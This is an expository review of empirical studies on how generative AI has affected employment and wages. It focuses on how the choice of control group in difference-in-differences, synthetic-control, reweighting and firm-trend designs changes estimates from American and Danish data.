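Some of the payroll results already bear on the first row. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues put three measures of Claude use into one regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a 9.8-point fall in young workers' employment (standard error 1.8). The corresponding estimate for use that assists the worker was +1.6 points (2.1). The association with automation is weaker for older workers. Interest rates and lost schooling don't obviously explain the difference between automation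 and assistance, but the tasks that people hand over completely may also be the routine ones that firms cut first in a downturn.

The decline in exposed occupations was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, at about 19% for young workers in the most exposed fifth. However, states where many people use AI probably also have more technology firms, graduates and remote work, so comparing states doesn't rule out most of the rival explanations.

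Payroll records could be used to follow people by year of birth, which would be a cleaner test of the schooling explanation. Separating the effects of AI from those of interest rates and remote work requires data on which firms use AI and when they started, as well as whom they hired, their debts and their rules on remote work. Frank and colleagues call for linked records of workers and firms that include actual use of language models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot yet build them from the ADP data because the firms in their sample are anonymous.

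## Does the answer change with a different comparison group?

Of two American studies of pay, one estimates that generative AI raised earnings in exposed occupations, and the other that it lowered wages. They use different control groups, but they also measure pay differently and cover different workers, so the choice of control group may not fully explain the conflicting results. Findings from studies of job advertisements, Danish firms and new graduates conflict in similar ways.

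### Control occupations weighted to fit the past

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used data from January 2010 to August 2025 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the American unemployment rate. They scored each occupation by the share of its O\*NET tasks that appear in conversations with Claude. Occupations above the median score are the treated group, and the rest are potential controls. In an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison, unemployment in the treated group rose by 1.2 percentage points (standard error 0.2) relative to the controls, and weekly earnings rose by $96 at 2010 prices (standard error $20).

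The event study undermines the first of these estimates, because unemployment in the two groups was already trending differently long before ChatGPT. This is probably because the data begin soon after a deep recession. Less exposed occupations started with higher unemployment, which had further to fall. As it fell, the exposed occupations' rate rose relative to theirs for reasons unrelated to AI.

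Synthetic difference-in-differences tries to correct for this by choosing two sets of weights. Let $\bar Y_t$ be the treated group's average outcome in month $t$, and $Y_{jt}$ the outcome in control occupation $j$. The unit weights $\omega_j$ make the weighted controls reproduce the treated group's history up to the release of ChatGPT at $T_0$:

$$\hat\omega = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{t \le T_0} \Bigl(\bar Y_t - \sum_j \omega_j Y_{jt}\Bigr)^2$$

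The time weights $\lambda_t$ pick out the earlier months that best predict the controls' average outcome after the release, $Y_{j,post}$:

$$\hat\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda} \sum_j \Bigl(\sum_{t \le T_0} \lambda_t Y_{jt} - Y_{j,post}\Bigr)^2$$

Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one. The estimate is then an ordinary difference-in-differences with weighted averages in place of simple ones:

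$$\hat\tau = \Bigl(\bar Y_{post} - \sum_t \hat\lambda_t \bar Y_t\Bigr) - \sum_j \hat\omega_j \Bigl(Y_{j,post} - \sum_t \hat\lambda_t Y_{jt}\Bigr)$$

Here is an invented case with unemployment rates in per cent.

| | Normal year | Recession | Recovery | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupation | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Control A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Control B | 7 | 17 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 75% A and 25% B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 |

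The recession affects control B far more than the exposed occupation. A simple comparison with the average of A and B, using all three earlier years as the baseline, gives a rise of 0.9 points. Weighting A at three quarters and B at one quarter reproduces the exposed occupation's history exactly. The normal year and the recovery year each get half the time weight, and the recession year gets none, because the normal and recovery years together predict where A and B ended up. With these weights, the estimated rise drops to 0.2 points.

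Chen and colleagues describe the kind of bias that unit weights remove using a model in which untreated outcomes contain a term $\gamma_i v_t$. For example, $v_t$ could be the state of the business cycle and $\gamma_i$ how strongly occupation $i$ responds to it. Ordinary parallel trends requires the average $\gamma_i$ to be the same in both groups, while unit weights are chosen to give the weighted controls the same sensitivity as the exposed occupations. This works only for forces that were already affecting outcomes before the release. If a new kind of shock hit office work in late 2022, the exposed occupations could still have diverged from their controls, however closely the two had matched before.

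The method needs complete data for every occupation it compares, so Chen and colleagues ran it separately for each treated occupation, using whichever controls had matching records, and averaged the results. The average effect on unemployment is +0.2 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 4.1% in the treated occupations over the two years before ChatGPT. Weekly earnings rose by an average of $89 at 2010 prices, but fell in some occupations. They give no standard errors for these two averages in the text, so it is unclear how large a rise in unemployment the data rule out.

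### Occupations in the same industry or firm

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, ask a narrower question, which is whether pay in exposed occupations fell behind pay in other occupations of the same industry or firm. They study American industries that rely on office work, such as information, finance and professional services. There is no separate control group. They use the exposure score by Eloundou and colleagues as a continuous treatment and estimate

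$$y_{ojt} = \alpha_{oj} + \lambda_{jt} + \beta\,(AI_o \times Post_t) + \theta\,(WFH_o \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{ojt}$$

where $o$ is an occupation, $j$ an industry and $WFH_o$ the share of the occupation's job advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT. The industry-by-year effect $\lambda_{jt}$ removes anything that moved pay throughout an industry in a given year, including a slump in technology or a rise in interest rates that hit all its occupations equally.

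In official wage statistics for 431 occupations in 37 industries, the coefficient for the log median hourly wage is −0.078 (standard error 0.016). Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure is therefore associated with a median wage about 4.6% lower (95% interval roughly 3% to 6%). The yearly coefficients from 2018 to 2021 are between −0.005 and +0.016 and show no sign of an earlier decline.

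Two features of this estimate make it less secure than the interval suggests. Azar and colleagues cluster the standard errors by broad industry, of which there are fewer than 20, and not by occupation, the level at which exposure varies. The size of the estimate also depends heavily on weights that they use to make exposed and less exposed occupations more comparable:

$$w_i = \frac{f(AI_i)}{f(AI_i \mid X_i)}$$

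Each job's weight is how common its exposure score is overall, divided by how common that score is among jobs with the same features $X_i$, such as the broad occupation group and the scope for remote work. A clerical job therefore gets more weight if its score is unusual for clerical work. This is the continuous version of propensity-score weighting. Without these weights, the coefficient falls to −0.021 (0.009), or about 1.3% over the same range of exposure. With a different model for the weights, it is −0.116 (0.059).

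Azar and colleagues find no statistically significant change in employment, but their coefficient is −0.188 with a standard error of 0.177. Over the same range of exposure, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 10%. Their conclusion that AI affected wages before employment therefore rests on an estimate that doesn't rule out a very large fall in employment.

Azar and colleagues also use records from Revelio, a company that compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements, to compare occupations within the same firm and year. Starting pay at the 90th percentile of exposure fell relative to pay at the 10th, by an average of 5.8% after ChatGPT's release and by 10.8% in the first half of 2026. Revelio partly estimates starting pay from job titles and other features, which could create a false pattern, but advertised wages fell too. The decline also remained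 in comparisons of jobs within the same detailed occupation, where exposure differs only because firms employ different specialists, so a slump across the whole occupation could not explain it.

In the same data, the share of workers leaving their employer each year fell by 3.0 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, or 18.6% of its earlier average. Nearly all of the fall was in moves to another job within 90 days, and other separations hardly changed. Office workers had changed jobs unusually often after the pandemic, but a return to normal doesn't seem to fully explain the fall, because the gap in job changes between more and less exposed occupations was about the same in 2018 as in 2022.

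Azar and colleagues propose that exposed workers had fewer outside offers, which let firms hold down pay without losing staff. They test this by estimating how strongly departures respond to the wages a firm advertises. At the average exposure of the most exposed fifth, a 1% higher wage went with 5.2% fewer departures before ChatGPT and 2.9% fewer afterwards. In the least exposed fifth, the figure fell only from 1.9% to 1.4%. Weaker demand for exposed workers or pickier employers would each produce this pattern, so the result doesn't establish why outside offers fell.

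### How the controls could reverse the sign

Suppose pay rises by 4% in exposed occupations, by 7% in less exposed occupations at the same firms, and by 1% in less exposed occupations elsewhere. Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones at the same firms gives a difference of −3 percentage points, while comparing them with those elsewhere gives +3.

The better estimate depends on why pay rose so much at those firms. If demand for their services grew sharply for reasons unrelated to AI, then without AI the exposed workers would have had the same 7% rise as their colleagues, and −3 is right. If AI made the firms more profitable and they shared the gain among all their staff, pay would have risen by 1% without AI, so the exposed workers gained 3 points from AI and their colleagues gained 6. The industry and firm effects in Azar and colleagues' regressions would remove that shared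 gain along with the effects of unrelated growth in demand.

The two studies differ in how they measure pay as well as in their controls. Chen and colleagues use average earnings in dollars, while Azar and colleagues use the logarithm of median or starting wages. Between December 2022 and August 2025, average weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the other half. If the first group had started at $1,000 a week and the second at $600, both would have grown by about 10%, and a comparison in logs would show almost no effect. Weighting the controls helps only if some less exposed occupations are as well paid as the treated ones, because a weighted average can't exceed its highest value.

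A change in the survey may matter more. Until early 2024, the Current Population Survey recorded all weekly earnings above $2,884 as $2,884. From April 2024, it used the average earnings of the top 3% instead. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it. If 12% of workers in exposed occupations and 2% in the others earned more than the old limit, and the average recorded for them rose to $4,500, the gap between the groups would widen by $162 a week, or about $110 at 2010 prices. The new rule covers 17 of the 33 months after the release, so it would add about $57 to the estimate, nearly two thirds of the reported gain. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since earnings in the exposed occupations rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. The change would not affect an occupation's median earnings unless more than half of its workers earned above the limit.

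The evidence for lower relative pay within office industries therefore looks stronger than the evidence for higher earnings in exposed occupations generally, though the size of the fall in relative pay is uncertain. Repeating Chen and colleagues' analysis with log median earnings would show how much of the disagreement could still be due to the different control groups.

### Occupations with equal exposure

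Exposure scores count a task as exposed whether AI would assist the worker or replace her. Liu, Wang and Yu's 2025 World Bank working paper, *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, tries to isolate replacement by comparing occupations that are about equally exposed to generative AI but differ in how easily it could substitute for the worker. The treated group has above-median substitution scores and the control group has below-median ones. The outcome is the number of job advertisements, based on 285 million that the company Lightcast collected between early 2018 and mid-2025.

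After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements in the treated occupations fell by an average of 12% relative to the controls. Liu, Wang and Yu report that the gap grew from 6% in the first year to 18% by the third. The gap was 20% for jobs that did not require extensive experience and 40% in administrative support. Like the comparison by type of Claude use in the payroll study, this design should remove most shocks shared across computer-based work.

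The design is less able to rule out shocks that hit more substitutable occupations harder, such as firms moving routine office work abroad. The precision of the estimates is also in doubt. An online summary of the paper lists 400 placebo tests and standard errors clustered by occupation and quarter. Equivalent clustering produced far too many false effects when Bertrand and colleagues tested it on imaginary laws.

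If AI also created work in the control occupations, the 12% overstates the loss in the treated ones. That could explain why the paper's result differs from that of a 2026 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* also uses Lightcast data, but finds a general slowdown in hiring with little sign of a separate decline due to AI. It compares occupations by exposure alone, so its averages would hide opposite effects on the occupations AI replaces and those it assists.

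### Chatbot users and non-users in Denmark

None of these studies observes who uses AI. Denmark has surveys that do, linked to monthly payroll records, so researchers there can compare users with non-users. The difficulty is that people and firms choose whether to adopt. If $A = 1$ for adopters and $\Delta Y(0)$ is the change in an outcome that would have happened without adoption, then

$$E[\Delta Y \mid A=1] - E[\Delta Y \mid A=0] = ATT + \underbrace{E[\Delta Y(0) \mid A=1] - E[\Delta Y(0) \mid A=0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

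The selection term is positive if workers whose pay was already rising take up chatbots first, and negative if firms adopt AI while cutting staff for other reasons. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) find in *Who Adopts AI?* that firm size, digital infrastructure and the education of the workforce all predict adoption in Denmark. If these features also affect growth, differencing does not remove that effect.

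Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ask whether chatbot users have fared differently from similar non-users. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as software development, customer support and teaching. They compare workers who had used a chatbot at work with a control group of non-users in the same occupation whose employers did not encourage use, adjusting for age, sex and experience.

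Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than the control group, and other users about 4% more. In the payroll records, both premiums already existed before November 2022, so they reflect which workers adopted chatbots rather than an effect of adoption. From then until December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and their confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result is the same for daily users and for those who say they save more than an hour a day.

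The 2% limit comes from a regression that gives users their own linear trend, because their earnings had been growing slightly faster before ChatGPT. The trend is fitted to the whole period, so it also absorbs part of any effect that builds up gradually. For example, by December 2024, users were working more in newly entered occupations, by about 4% of a full-time job, but the regression with the trend gives only 1.3%. The monthly earnings estimates without the trend exclude effects above 3%, which is the safer limit.

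The worker sample includes only people who held one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. It omits people who had lost such a job by then and graduates who never got one, so this comparison could not detect displacement. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compare workplaces that encourage chatbot use with those that do not. Total hours at the two kinds of workplace moved together to within 2%. So did the hours of people employed there before ChatGPT, whom the records follow even after they leave. The change in the share of early-career workers differed by less than a third of a percentage point between the two. About 43% of workplaces encourage use, so encouragement could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the overall share of early-career workers.

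Some workers in the control workplaces also use AI, however. Where employers took no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged it. If the effect on hours is proportional to the share of users, a 2% difference in hours between these two groups would imply a difference of nearly 6% between a workplace with no users and one where everyone is a user (2/0.35 = 5.7). The study is therefore better evidence about employers' policies than about AI use itself.

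Spillovers could also make users and non-users look alike, since both would have lost if AI had lowered pay throughout these occupations. But 99.5% of non-users told Humlum and Vestergaard that chatbots had not affected their earnings, and the 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. Workers may not realize they missed a pay rise, but a large effect on the whole group would probably have shown up in one of these figures.

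### Firms measured against their own earlier path

In September 2026, economists at Denmark's central bank published a less reassuring result. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compared them with firms in the same industry that reported no use. Adopters were larger from the start, so the study first fits a straight line to each firm's log employment in 2021 and 2022 and extends it forward. The outcome is the distance from that line:

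$$\tilde y_{ft} = y_{ft} - (\hat a_f + \hat g_f\, t)$$

Here $\hat g_f$ is firm $f$'s earlier growth rate. The estimate in each month is the average of $\tilde y_{ft}$ among adopters minus its average among non-adopters. It shows whether adopters fell further short of their earlier path than non-adopters did.

Adopters were 6% behind after two years and 11% behind by late 2025, a statistically significant gap. The entire gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, which fell about 15% short, while larger adopters stayed on their path. The firms hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. Employment in AI-exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and wages did not respond.

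Bonin and colleagues report that both groups followed their trends almost identically before 2023. This is a weak check, because fitting a line to each firm's 2021 and 2022 data removes any trend in those years. The more important assumption is that, without AI, adopters' growth in those two years would have continued as reliably as other firms' growth. Suppose adopters had grown by 5% a year and non-adopters by 2%, partly because firms that were recovering well from the pandemic had money to try new software. If both then grew by 2% a year and AI had no effect, adopters would be about 6% behind their path after two years and 9% behind by late 2025. This false gap would widen steadily, much as the reported one does. It would probably be largest among small firms, whose growth in any two years is a poor guide to the next three.

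The concentration in exposed occupations counts against this explanation, although such firms may also have over-hired for those jobs in 2021 and 2022. Comparing adopters with non-adopters that had grown equally fast would test this directly. In *Prompting Change*, a set of slides from June 2026, Bonin and colleagues reweighted the non-adopters to match adopters' earlier size, wage bill, hours and hourly pay, but they don't list growth. The reweighting raised the estimated shortfall from about 8% to about 14%. Both estimates use the same adopters, outcome and months, so the whole difference comes from the control group.

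Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may make its AI and staffing decisions as part of one strategy. They also find no visible effect on total employment in Denmark. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, takes this to mean that people whom adopters would otherwise have hired found work elsewhere. If some of them joined non-adopters in the same industry, that would have widened the measured gap.

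Another way to deal with selection is to use an instrument, something that changes a firm's chance of adopting AI but has no other connection with its employment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, predict adoption by European firms from the adoption rates of similar American firms. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4% and find no loss of employment. A European firm's own restructuring cannot affect what American firms do, which removes one source of selection. But American adoption could affect European employment directly, for example by helping American firms take customers from European competitors, and a boom in an industry could raise adoption and hiring on both continents.

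The two Danish studies disagree less than they seem to. Part of the central bank's 11% arose in 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, but its 6% at two years is still outside their 2% limit. AI use probably differs more between the central bank's adopters and controls than between Humlum and Vestergaard's groups, because its adopters started when only 15% of firms used AI and its controls reported no use. The central bank's study also covers all occupations, and its result comes from small firms. The other difference is the projected growth path. If adopters' earlier growth was temporary, that projection may explain more of the disagreement than AI does.

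### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Researchers can also compare people by age and education without assigning them to an occupation, which matters for those who have not yet had a job. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, ask whether unemployment among new American graduates rose in June, July and August 2026. The treated group is people aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree who have left education. The two control groups are older graduates and young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu compare summers with other summers because the unemployment rate for young graduates is normally almost 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

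They find no significant increase, either over earlier summers or relative to either control group. Adding people who want a job but are not actively looking raises the measured rate by nearly 2 points but does not change this result. The control groups are older graduates, who are also exposed to a slump in graduate work, and young non-graduates, who also have difficulty finding a first job. A hiring freeze that hurt only young graduates would not have affected either group, so it would have shown up as an increase relative to both.

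This null result is good evidence against a sudden jump in 2026 but weaker evidence against a slow rise, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four previous years, three of which came entirely after ChatGPT's release. If AI had added 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 percentage points to graduate unemployment in the summers of 2022 to 2025 and 2 points in 2026, the average baseline would already include 0.75 points and the comparison would show a rise of only 1.25. Sampling error could hide a rise of that size. With 1,500 graduates in the survey and a true rate of 7%, the measured rate would have a 95% margin of error of 1.3 points, and comparing it with a control group would add that group's sampling error.

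The payroll study also used a different outcome from unemployment, namely young workers' employment in exposed occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop lowers that figure without being unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to AI exposure or remote work across occupations, and found some evidence of a link with remote work.

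### Which disagreements come from the control group?

Three of the contrasts below change only the comparison and come from a single research team. They are the clearest evidence that the choice of controls matters, although the weights in the two American studies also change the baseline months or the jobs the estimate describes. The studies in the other rows differ in several ways.

| Results | Differences in outcome, population or period | Differences in the comparison |
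|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in exposed occupations: +1.2 or +0.2 points (Chen and colleagues) | None of substance | All less exposed occupations, or a weighted mix with a similar history |
| Median wages: −4.6% or −1.3% (Azar and colleagues) | None | With or without weights for comparable jobs |
| Employment at Danish adopters: −8% or −14% (Bonin and colleagues, June version) | None | Non-adopters as they are, or reweighted to resemble adopters |
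| Pay: +$89 a week (Chen and colleagues) or −4.6% (Azar and colleagues) | Average dollars or log median wages; all industries or office industries; a change in how the survey records high earnings | Occupations across the economy, or in the same industry |
| Job advertisements: −12% (Liu, Wang and Yu) or little distinct decline (Liberty Street Economics) | Similar data | Equally exposed but less replaceable occupations, or less exposed ones |
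| Danish employment: within 2% (Humlum and Vestergaard) or −11% (Bonin and colleagues) | Eleven occupations to 2024, or all occupations to late 2025, with the decline only in small firms | Workplaces where many use chatbots unprompted, or firms reporting no AI and each firm's projected growth |
| Young people: no significant rise in unemployment (Fairlie and Wu) or a 19% employment shortfall (payroll study) | Having any job, or having one in an exposed occupation; change since 2022–25, or since November 2022 | Other age and education groups, or less exposed occupations |
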